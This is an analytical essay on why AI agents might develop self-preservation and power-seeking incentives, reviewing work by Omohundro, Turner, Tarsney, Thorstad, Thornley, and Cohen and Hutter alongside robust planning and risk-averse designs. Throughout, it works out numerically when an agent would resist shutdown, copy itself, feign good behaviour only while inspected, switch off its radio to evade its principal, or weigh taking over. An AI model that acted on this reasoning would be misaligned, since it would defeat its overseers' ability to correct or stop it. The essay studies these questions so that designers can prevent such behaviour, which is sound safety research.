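The agent stops adding layers at 0.999. If the designer made survival worth 10,000, it would add one more and stop at 0.9999. If the layers used up nothing that its objective counts, it would never stop adding them, even if they took a great deal from the principal.

According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a rational agent would shift resources between uses until a little more would add the same expected utility in each. A robot that values both samples and survival would therefore return resources to sampling once another layer of protection would add less expected utility than another sample. If it valued only survival, it would divide all its resources among different kinds of protection.

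Discounting also restrains the robot's precautions, because it limits how much a long life can be worth. Without discounting, reducing the daily hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent raises the robot's expected time in operation from 1,000 days to 10,000. With γ = 0.95, the same reduction raises its expected discounted days only from 19.6 to 20.0, and even perfect safety would give it only 20. This restraint weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, expected discounted days rise from 500 to 909, so a designer who raises γ to improve long-term planning also makes extreme precautions worthwhile.

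A designer might try to end the spending by capping the reward, for example by giving full reward once the survival probability reaches 0.999. If the reward uses the agent's own estimate, the agent can stop there, but it now has a reason to prefer optimistic estimates. If the reward depends on the true probability, the agent can't be certain that it has reached the target, so it always has a reason to raise its confidence further. For example, if it is 95 per cent sure, more sensors or another layer of protection would make it 99 per cent sure.

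### Resources, copies and evaluators

Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. He argues that the robot would harden its body, spread copies of itself across different places, and break into computers and rob banks to pay for better chess. Each conclusion depends on its own assumption, and a designer can check these assumptions one at a time.

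An agent has a reason to acquire resources if they improve its survival or its work by more than it loses in getting them. With a stake of 10, equipment that raises the chance of successful resistance from 0.3 to 0.5 is worth 2. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) says that resources help with almost all goals and that systems pursuing those goals have no built-in concern for whom they hurt in getting them. The alarming conclusion depends on this lack of concern. The chess robot robs banks because nothing in its utility function penalizes robbery. A robot that lost 50 points for taking someone's battery would take it only if the battery were worth more than 50.

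Copying helps a survival agent only if its "alive" flag counts copies. Copying can help an agent with unfinished work without such a rule, as long as the copy keeps doing the same work. Omohundro expects agents that have copied themselves to go on protecting the original, because each is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. But if the agent trusts its copy, copying weakens its reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a copy would complete 80 per cent of work worth 10. The original then loses only 2 by shutting down, and it complies, but the principal still has to find the copy.

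An agent has reason to hide its usual behaviour from evaluators only if the evaluation affects whether it continues, it can tell when the evaluation is taking place, and it gains more than it loses by pretending. Suppose inspectors would scrap a robot with probability 0.4 if it behaved as usual, and with probability 0.1 if it behaved as they wished. If survival is worth 10 to the robot, behaving well during the inspection gains it 3. If it loses 2 for each day of good behaviour and the inspection lasts one day, it pretends. If the inspection could fall on any of 20 days and the robot can't tell which, it would have to behave well on all of them and lose 40, so it behaves as usual and the inspectors see that behaviour. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the wider argument about self-preservation, but in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he agrees that agents with bad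 goals may have incentives to deceive people about those goals.

### The general argument for self-preservation

These calculations all start from an objective that the designer knows, but the general argument for self-protection is meant to hold for almost any objective. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that the argument for self-protection is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

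The argument assumes that the machine chooses whatever best achieves its goal. In his talk, Omohundro defends this assumption with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste resources by its own standards. Other agents can exploit such faults, and he argues that a system able to improve itself would try to find and remove them, until it came close to maximising expected utility. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes from this that nobody has to program the drives in deliberately. Nick Bostrom later generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that survival and some other things would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

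Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with an environment and ask which policies would be best under different reward functions. To avoid assuming how likely each function is, they take any one function and rearrange which states get which rewards. An action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if more of the rearrangements favour it.

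Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the field or in the workshop. The states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order, and the agent cares about its average reward in the long run. The off state gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, so staying on is best in the other four. With nine permanent states in which the agent is on and ten different rewards, shutdown is best in only one tenth of the assignments. Turner and colleagues treat being off as one of many possible permanent states, whereas Omohundro assumes that a machine earns nothing once it is off.

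They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V* is the value of the best policy for it. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If the agent can either stay in its present state or move to one other state and stay there, the present state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two states' rewards.

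Turner and colleagues' main results concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, which they illustrate with Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the rewards vary, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, because death leads only to the "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of endings. They also conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

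Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not assume that agents add up rewards over time. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, though he doubts the argument that any sufficiently capable agent must do so. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. A destroyed agent has only one such distribution available. If a surviving agent could get that same distribution by doing nothing, survival gives it every option that destruction would, and usually more. An agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, is then more likely to choose survival. In most such cases it is almost certain to, and will accept some loss to do so.

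Tarsney acknowledges that the condition about doing nothing is an idealisation. If the sampling robot refuses to shut down and sits still, the principal may spend the day looking for it and the replacement can't use the charger, so the outcome is different from the one in which the robot complied.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict choices in every situation. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 can get an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 can get 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We therefore can't predict the agent's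 choice without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney expects the argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

Survival can also turn from a means into an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the human wants the agent to shut down, so under the general argument the agent has no reason to stay on. But if the reward also gives credit for steps that help to achieve the goal, such as driving towards the off switch, the agent may stay on to keep collecting that credit. This fault resembles the looping that Kostrikov and colleagues found in imitation learning. A designer can catch it by checking whether progress towards shutdown earns more reward than shutdown itself.

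### What the argument still has to assume

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether any of this shows that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He concludes that both the informal and the formal arguments need substantial further assumptions. (He also considers experiments on language models and finds them too limited to support that claim.)

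His objection to the informal argument is that an agent may have many goals. Survival can help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad compares this with his own attitude to money, which would help with many of his goals but doesn't lead him to rob banks. The same objection fits into the resistance inequality. If the agent loses D by defying a request, it resists only when

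$$(b+W)\,q>c+D$$

With a stake of 10, q = 0.3 and c = 2, the agent complies if D is above 1. With a stake of 1,000, D has to exceed 298. Thorstad is right that the usefulness of survival for one goal doesn't determine what the agent will do. The example also shows why a respectful agent isn't automatically safe, since a weight that is large enough for a small job may be too small for a large one.

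The formal argument Thorstad examines most closely is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent someone else from pressing it. If all six of the theorem's conditions hold, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably act to prevent the pressing. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. This makes both c and D zero in the inequality, so any positive stake is enough.

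Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something foul than not, but drops it when told to. A request also carries information, because people who urgently ask a machine to stop may have seen a danger it has missed. Suppose the agent's remaining work is worth 10 if all is well and −1,000 if it would cause serious harm, and the agent puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000. W is then about 9, and with q = 0.3 and c = 2 the agent would resist an unexplained interruption. If people are 50 times as likely to send an urgent request when the danger is real, the request raises the chance of harm to nearly 5 per cent. W falls to about −38 and the agent complies. Some designs that make an agent uncertain about its goal rely on a similar effect.

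This is a good reply for an agent whose objective counts the harm. Thorstad allows that an agent with little concern for people would be different, and asks those who expect such agents to argue for that expectation. A survival bonus provides part of that argument, because the request can change the agent's estimate of W but does not lower the bonus, b. With a bonus of 50 in the same example, the stake after the request is still about 12, and the agent resists.

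Thorstad objects to how Turner and colleagues count. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. In the three-state example, suppose we split "switched off" into ten permanent states, each with a different idle pattern on the robot's screen, and give all twelve endings different rewards. Some form of shutdown would then be best in ten twelfths of the assignments. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the idle patterns alike, but that reply relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the counting was supposed to work without such knowledge.

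Thorstad makes a related objection to a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who extended the argument to trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, every function that favours shutdown then has equally likely counterparts that favour some other state, so shutdown becomes less likely as the number of such states grows. Thorstad gives the example of a person who finds an unattended albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it or scare children with it, but adding more bad options hardly makes a decent person more likely to choose one, because what they learned from similar cases carries over. This objection seems right, and it means the result can't give precise odds. But Thorstad accepts that agents may get too little practice with shutdown requests for the right lesson to carry over.

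Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They write that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in the environments they describe, but that designers' efforts to specify good rewards are such information. They still worry that rewards without the incentive to seek power may be hard to specify. Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power, and answers that someone who doesn't know an agent's goals should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the formal results as proofs about optimal policies and measurements in small simulated worlds. It also repeats Turner's own caution that trained policies don't necessarily optimise the reward used to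 train them.

Most of this dispute is about what to expect from an agent whose goals nobody knows, but the designer of a survival term knows at least one of the agent's goals. The value of b is in the code, and the designer can estimate W, q and c for a particular job without counting reward functions or deciding whether the agent could cause a catastrophe. If the inequality holds by a wide margin, Thorstad's objections should give the designer little reassurance unless the objective also includes the concern for people that he has in mind. Only tests of the trained agent can show whether it acts on the inequality.

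## Planning for the worst case among plausible probabilities

The resistance inequality needs a value for q, and every survival calculation needs a hazard, but the designer may have only a range for either. A worst-case objective uses only the worst value in the range, as in the choice between the ridge and the marsh.

### From Ellsberg's urn to robust planning

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg popularised a choice in which many people seem to plan for the worst case. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet that a ball drawn at random is red than that it is black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. But someone who picks the bet with the higher worst-case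 chance of winning would have both preferences. Red has a 1/3 chance whatever the mix, while the chance of black could be zero. "Black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance whatever the mix, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned the pattern into a theory in 1989. Expected utility theory requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of the two a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the odds of the third gamble are known. They added that someone who is indifferent between two gambles should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since mixing can be a hedge. A person who satisfies these and the other usual axioms acts as if they judged each gamble by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. The axioms don't determine which distributions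 belong in the set.

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published versions for decisions over many steps in 2005. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

$$\sup_\pi\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P)$$

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π under the transition probabilities P, and 𝒫 is the set of plausible ones. (Sup and inf are the maximum and minimum, or the limits the values approach if they never reach one.)

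The first step is to choose 𝒫. A designer with records can take the observed frequencies and include every probability within some margin of them, with a wider margin where the records are thin. For the two sites from earlier, suppose the set contains only 1 per cent a day for site A, and both 0 and 2 per cent a day for site B. The second step is to find the worst model in the set for each policy. For the policy of choosing site B, that is the model with 2 per cent a day. The third step is to choose the policy with the best worst case.

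Over 100 days, the worst-case probability of survival is 0.366 at A and 0.133 at B, so the robot goes to A, although B has the better average. Its chance of survival is then 23 percentage points higher than at B if B's mudbank is unstable, and 63 points lower if the mudbank is stable.

Whether the error persists from day to day makes no difference to the worst case, though it made a large difference to the average. If the mud might shift every night, and the designer can't rule out a 2 per cent hazard on every one of those nights, B still scores 0.133.

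#### Learning which model is true

Researchers often describe the second step as a game in which an adversary picks the probabilities after the agent has picked its policy. In the basic version the adversary picks only once, so the agent can learn from what happens. Grand-Clément gives an example, adapted here to the delta. Every other day the robot chooses between two channels. One always leads to a sample the next day and the other never does, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it must use the same rule every time, it can do no better than toss a coin, which yields 4.9 discounted samples at γ = 0.95. If it can remember, it tosses a coin once, sees what happens and uses the right channel from then on. This yields 9.3, close to the 9.7 it would get if it knew the right channel from the start.

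So a worst-case objective is compatible with learning, and a policy that ignores its history may do much worse than one that uses it. But in this example the robot loses one sample if it guesses wrong, whereas at site B a wrong guess would mean the principal loses the robot.

#### Making the calculation feasible

Grand-Clément proves that for some sets, even finding the worst-case score of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Most practical methods therefore use "rectangular" sets, in which the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state, or for each state and action, separately. In the second kind, the planner can work one step at a time, as in ordinary planning:

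$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Here v(s) is the worst-case value of state s, and 𝒫_{s,a} is the set of plausible probabilities for action a in that state.

The shortcut can combine dangers that can't occur together. Suppose a route crosses two channels, and high water in one always means low water in the other. Crossing a channel carries a hazard of 2 per cent at high water and none at low water. The robot then has a 98 per cent chance of crossing both on any tide. A rectangular planner assumes high water in both and calculates 96 per cent, so it would reject this route for one with a known survival probability of 97 per cent.

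### Between the average and the worst case

A designer who finds the worst case too severe can start from a reference model P and let the adversary depart from it at a price. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's model Q and the reference. For a quantity U that the agent wants to be large, the score is

$$\min_Q\left\{\mathbb E_Q[U]+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}=-\frac1\varepsilon\log\mathbb E_P\!\left[e^{-\varepsilon U}\right]$$

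As ε approaches 0 the price becomes prohibitive and the score approaches the ordinary average. As ε grows, the score approaches the worst case.

The other common compromise averages only the worst fraction α of the possibilities:

$$\max_c\left\{c-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[\max(c-U,0)\big]\right\}$$

Finance uses this rule under the name conditional value at risk. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

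To apply either rule to site B, let U be the chance of surviving 100 days, which is 1 under one hazard and 0.133 under the other, and let the reference model give each hazard a probability of one half. Site A has only one possible hazard, so it scores 0.366 under every rule.

| Rule | B's score | Choice |
|---|---:|---|
| Average | 0.566 | B |
| Penalty, ε = 1 | 0.475 | B |
| Worst 80 per cent | 0.458 | B |
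| Worst 60 per cent | 0.277 | A |
| Penalty, ε = 5 | 0.269 | A |
| Worst case | 0.133 | A |

The choice changes when ε is about 2.5, or when α is about 68 per cent. Neither number has an obvious meaning for a field robot, so a designer would do better to look at the choices each setting produces than to pick a value that sounds moderate.

The designer also has to decide whether the rule averages over hazards, as in the table, or over outcomes from a simulator, where U is 1 if the robot is alive on day 100 and 0 if it isn't. The same formula can give opposite answers in the two cases. At site A the robot has a 63 per cent chance of being lost, so the worst 60 per cent of its outcomes are all losses and A scores 0. B scores 0.277, so the rule chooses B. Averaging over hazards guards against ambiguity, while averaging over outcomes guards against risk and doesn't favour A for having a known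 hazard.

#### Running out of money under ambiguity

Bayraktar and Zhang (2014), in *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin Under Ambiguity Aversion*, apply the penalty to an investor who wants to avoid running out of money before dying. Their investor can estimate how much a risky asset's price fluctuates but not its average return, which would take centuries of data. The objective is

$$\inf_\pi\;\sup_Q\left\{Q(\text{ruin before death})-\frac1\varepsilon\,h(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

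where h is the same divergence, measured only up to the time of death. The problem is similar for an agent that pays its own running costs, if we read "death" as the natural end of its job.

Suppose an investor has 20 units, spends 1 a year and counts as ruined when only 1 is left. The bank pays 2 per cent, the risky asset is thought to return 10 per cent with a volatility of 15 per cent, and the investor has a 4 per cent yearly death rate. An investor who trusts the 10 per cent estimate should start with about 12 of the 20 units in the asset, and Bayraktar and Zhang's formulas then give a 0.8 per cent chance of ruin. In the pure worst case, the adversary can make the asset's return arbitrarily bad, so the best policy is never to invest in it. The money in the bank then lasts 24.5 years, which the investor has a 37 per cent chance of outliving. If the 10 per cent estimate is right, never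 investing makes ruin close to fifty times as likely.

The case without natural death is stranger. At a wealth of 20 the investor should put 15 units in the asset at any finite ε, however little they trust the estimate. The formula shows why. If p is the lowest probability of ruin under the reference model, the penalised score is

$$\frac1\varepsilon\log\big(1+(e^\varepsilon-1)\,p\big)$$

This value rises with p, so minimising it also minimises p. When death is impossible, ambiguity aversion therefore increases the reported danger without changing the behaviour. It affects the investment only when death is possible, because the adversary can then distort the market but not the time of death. A designer who adds such a penalty to an agent should therefore check that it changes what the agent does.

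Bayraktar and Zhang assume that the investor knows the death rate, because uncertainty about it would make the best plan change over time. This leaves an important gap for a survival objective, because the sampling robot doesn't know the hazard.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In robust planning, someone supplies the set of models before the agent starts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that earlier methods need roughly accurate probabilities for every part of the environment, including the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. Nobody could get accurate probabilities for those failures without observing them. Their idealised agent instead builds its set of models from its own beliefs.

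The agent starts with a probability for each of a countable collection of world-models and updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy whose value is highest under the worst of those models:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}\;V^\pi_\nu$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of models it has taken and V is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

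At site B, an agent with β = 0.95 begins with both hazards in its set. After 146 robot-days without a loss, the probability of a stable bank passes 95 per cent and the agent removes the 2 per cent hazard from the set. But this agent would have chosen A, so it would never collect those 146 days of data itself.

Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's own worst-case value is 0.

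They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses by coin toss between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, and the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

#### Why it avoids unprecedented events

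The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. One possible model matches the true world exactly until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, this model fits every observation as well as the truth does, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, and any policy that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either chooses something else or asks the mentor.

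Let w(μ) be the agent's initial probability for the true world μ, and let c_E be the probability of the catastrophe model divided by that of the true one. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

If w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90 per cent over the agent's whole lifetime. At β = 0.999 the guaranteed probability is 0. The agent has to be extremely pessimistic unless it already has a good model of how the world works. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w(μ) first through a long period of mentor-led action.

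This guarantee is more useful for a survival objective than a list of forbidden actions because the designer never has to describe E. If the mentor has never disabled the off switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the theorem also applies to unprecedented events that the designer wants. If an agent has never pressed its own off button, pressing it on request is unprecedented too, so the mentor may have to demonstrate it.

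Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally and without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism discourages an agent from taking control of its own reward, as Ring and Orseau's agent does with the delusion box. The agent may have one model in which reward is the number entered at a keyboard and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard would earn a low reward under the second model, so a pessimistic agent that considers both plausible has little to gain from it.

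This agent is an ideal that is practical to compute only with very simple collections of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, and the proofs assume that the collection includes the true world. Planning for the worst case doesn't protect against a catastrophe that the agent's models can't represent.

### Pessimism in agents that learn from records

Practical forms of pessimism are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. The records aren't reliable evidence about actions that nobody took, so most algorithms give such actions a low value. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can produce good behaviour even when the reward is wrong.

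The researchers replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true reward multiplied by −1, and trained about 16,000 agents. In one dataset for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the recorded runs lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. An agent that only copied these runs lasted 540 steps. The next table gives the results for a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC.

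| Reward in the training data | Average steps completed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| True | 840 |
| Zero | 1,000 |
| Random | 999 |
| Negative of the true reward | 998 |

Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the wrong-reward agents' data, so the table uses the true-reward agent they trained with the same falls removed. Even so, an agent given no information about its task kept its balance longer than that true-reward agent.

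Their explanation is that a pessimistic learner behaves as if it were solving a problem with a constraint. Let r̃ be the reward in the data, and let c be 1 for any combination of state and action that the data doesn't contain and 0 otherwise. With enough pessimism, the agent approximately maximises r̃ while keeping the expected discounted total of c at 0. If r̃ is always 0, only the constraint is left, which gives the agent something close to a survival objective, where staying "alive" means staying within the combinations in the data.

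A small grid world shows how this can lead an agent to its goal, which is to reach a key and avoid lava. Runs that touched the lava ended early, while a run that reached the key could stay there forever. The learning algorithm starts from the lowest possible values and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that appears n times in the records. The records don't cover what follows an early end, so values there stay at their lowest. The agent therefore prefers the longest runs, which end at the key. It learned the same successful policy with each of the three wrong rewards.

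The success depends on long runs also being good runs. HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, can't fall in a way that ends the episode, so every run in its dataset lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained on that dataset with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour in the records. Wrong rewards also did more damage when the records came from many different policies, because the agent then had many ways to stay in situations the records covered, and some of those ways were poor.

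Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, by testing a few settings against the true score. A designer who had only the wrong reward couldn't do that. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pessimism can keep an agent close to the behavior in its records, but weaker evidence that a designer could rely on it without knowing the right reward. Pessimism can also preserve bad behavior found in the records. Li and colleagues warn that if the records contain a social bias, changing the rewards may not remove it.

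### When every action might be fatal

Suppose the robot's set of models also includes one in which an earthquake destroys everything in the delta on the first night. Site A, site B and the shed then all have a worst-case survival probability of 0, so the rule ranks them the same. The designer could leave the earthquake out because it affects every choice equally. This doesn't work if the set contains a different fatal model for each action, because every action then scores 0 even though no single model affects them all equally.

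A rule that considers the worst outcome, instead of the worst plausible probabilities, rates every site equally from the start, because a robot can be lost on its first day at any of them. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which this kind of pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent asks a mentor when its worst-case value is 0, which a robot out of radio range can't do. They assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, which ensures that the agent needs to ask for this reason only finitely often.

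The penalised rule handles the earthquake better. If the reference model assigns it a probability of one in a million, site A's score at ε = 2.5 falls by less than a millionth, whereas its worst-case score falls from 0.366 to 0. But the designer then has to specify how likely an earthquake is, which the worst-case objective was meant to avoid.

### Who draws the set

A small change in the highest plausible hazard can change where the robot goes. If B's hazard lies between 0 and 0.9 per cent, its worst-case chance of survival is 0.405 and the robot goes to B. If the range extends to 1.1 per cent, the worst case falls to 0.331 and the robot goes to A, even if B's two extremes are equally likely and its average chance of survival is 0.67. Anyone who wants the robot to go to B therefore has a reason to argue about whether the upper limit is 0.9 or 1.1 per cent, but no reason to gather evidence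 about the rest of the range.

Building the set from records makes the argument more orderly but doesn't settle it, because the robot's choice can depend on the confidence level. Suppose A has had 100 losses in 10,000 robot-days and B has had none in 300. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest plausible hazard is about 1.2 per cent for A and 1.0 per cent for B, so the robot goes to B. At 99 per cent, the limits are about 1.3 and 1.5 per cent, so it goes to A. Both levels are conventional, and neither is based on how much the principal would mind losing the robot.

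### Human intervention as a danger

A worst-case survival objective may give shutdown by the principal more weight than a flood, because people are harder to predict. Suppose a robot's flood risk is 1 per cent a day with its radio on, because the principal can warn it, and 2 per cent with the radio off. The principal can shut it down only while the radio is on. If the robot's best estimate of the shutdown risk is 0.2 per cent a day, its total risk with the radio on is about 1.2 per cent, so it keeps the radio on. But if it knows only that the shutdown risk is between 0 and 5 per cent, its worst-case total is about 6 per cent, which is higher than the 2 per cent with the radio off, so it switches the radio off.

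A robot that is 99 per cent sure the principal will restart it in the morning expects to lose little from an overnight pause. But if the robot plans for the worst case, and the models it considers plausible include one in which nobody restarts it, it treats every pause as destruction.

Agents that learn from records can acquire a similar aversion to being shut down without any survival term. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that people often stop a run before an accident, because the learner then avoids whatever led to the stop. But the learner would avoid it just as much if the person had stopped the run to install an update. Pessimism limits how the agent can avoid people, since it stays away from actions that the records don't contain, such as dismantling its radio. It can still favour routes on which nobody ever stopped it. A designer could reduce this effect by recording a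 requested shutdown as a lasting safe state, as Li and colleagues did for reaching a goal, so that the agent treats being off as familiar.

Worst-case planning can also make an agent less inclined to resist. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has a stake of 10 and a cost of 2, and its chance of success q is either 0 or 0.6. If it averages the two values, it resists, because the expected gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 exceeds the cost. A worst-case agent assumes that q is 0 and complies. The same rule that makes the robot switch off its radio in advance can therefore make it comply once the principal has reached the switch.

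The designer can limit the problem by restricting what the adversary controls. Bayraktar and Zhang let the adversary distort the market but not the time of death. For the sampling robot, the designer could let the adversary choose the flood hazard from a range but fix the shutdown hazard at 0.2 per cent. The robot would then keep its radio on if the worst flood hazard with the radio on is less than 1.8 per cent. It would still lose by being shut down, but it would no longer respond to uncertainty about the principal by assuming the worst.

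## Making the agent averse to risk

A designer who doesn't want the robot to assume the worst can make it risk-averse without changing its probabilities. But risk aversion has no effect when outcomes differ only in whether the robot survives.

### Alive or dead

Suppose an agent distinguishes only two outcomes, "alive" and "dead", and u(alive) is greater than u(dead). If a plan gives it a survival probability of p, the plan's expected utility is

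$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[u]&=p\,u(\text{alive})+(1-p)\,u(\text{dead})\\&=u(\text{dead})+p\,\big[u(\text{alive})-u(\text{dead})\big]\end{aligned}$$

The bracket is positive, so the plan with the higher p has the higher expected utility, whatever numbers the designer picks. Risk aversion affects how much an intermediate outcome is worth compared with the best and worst outcomes, and here there is no intermediate outcome.

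If all that matters is whether the robot is running on day 100, no utility function will make it choose site A, because its chance of still running is 0.366 there and 0.566 at site B. Averaging the logarithms did favour A earlier, but only because that method penalises ambiguity about the hazard, which a utility function over outcomes can't do.

Risk aversion starts to matter once outcomes vary by degree, as the length of a life does. In fact the discounted survival objective is already risk-averse about length of life. A robot that operates for D days scores

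$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{D-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.95, this curve flattens towards 20 as D grows, so each further day adds less. The robot therefore prefers 14 certain days of operation to a coin flip between operating forever and immediate destruction, because the 14 days score 10.2 and the coin flip scores 10. A designer who chose 0.95 only to make later rewards count for less has also made the robot averse to risk.

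### Constant absolute risk aversion

The same curve, with money in place of days, is the basis of a proposal by Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown theorem came up earlier, and the philosopher William MacAskill. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by a research organisation, they recommend that AI companies train their systems towards the utility function

$$u(w)=1-e^{-aw}$$

Here *w* is the AI's wealth, meaning what it owns plus the present value of the payments it expects, and *a* sets how risk-averse it is. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman proposed an earlier version of the idea.

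With a = 0.01 per dollar, a coin flip for $100 is worth as much to the AI as $38 for certain, so it would take a sure $40 instead. It would still choose a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

Economists call this attitude constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. "Constant" refers to what happens when the agent gets richer. If a gamble X is added to wealth w, the expected utility is

$$\mathbb E[u(w+X)]=1-e^{-aw}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-aX}\big]$$

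Existing wealth multiplies the last term by the same positive number for every gamble, so it never changes which gamble the agent prefers. With the square root, existing wealth can change the preference. The robot that preferred a sure 100 samples to an even chance of 250 or none would take the gamble if it already had 1,000.

Thornley and MacAskill want the AI's attitude to risk to stay constant, so that it doesn't become more willing to take risks as it earns more. This also makes training easier, because a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing what the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts money held by its copies as its own.

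They also want the function to have an upper limit. However large w becomes, u never exceeds 1, so no prize is big enough to justify a poor chance of winning it. The square root has no upper limit, so an agent using it would accept any odds for a large enough prize.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill discuss misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, people will modify it or shut it down, so it loses little by trying to take over. Paying the AI for its work, and letting it spend the money on paperclips after some vetting, would give it something to lose.

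A risk-neutral AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe will accept no less than half the universe to give up the attempt, even from someone it trusts completely.

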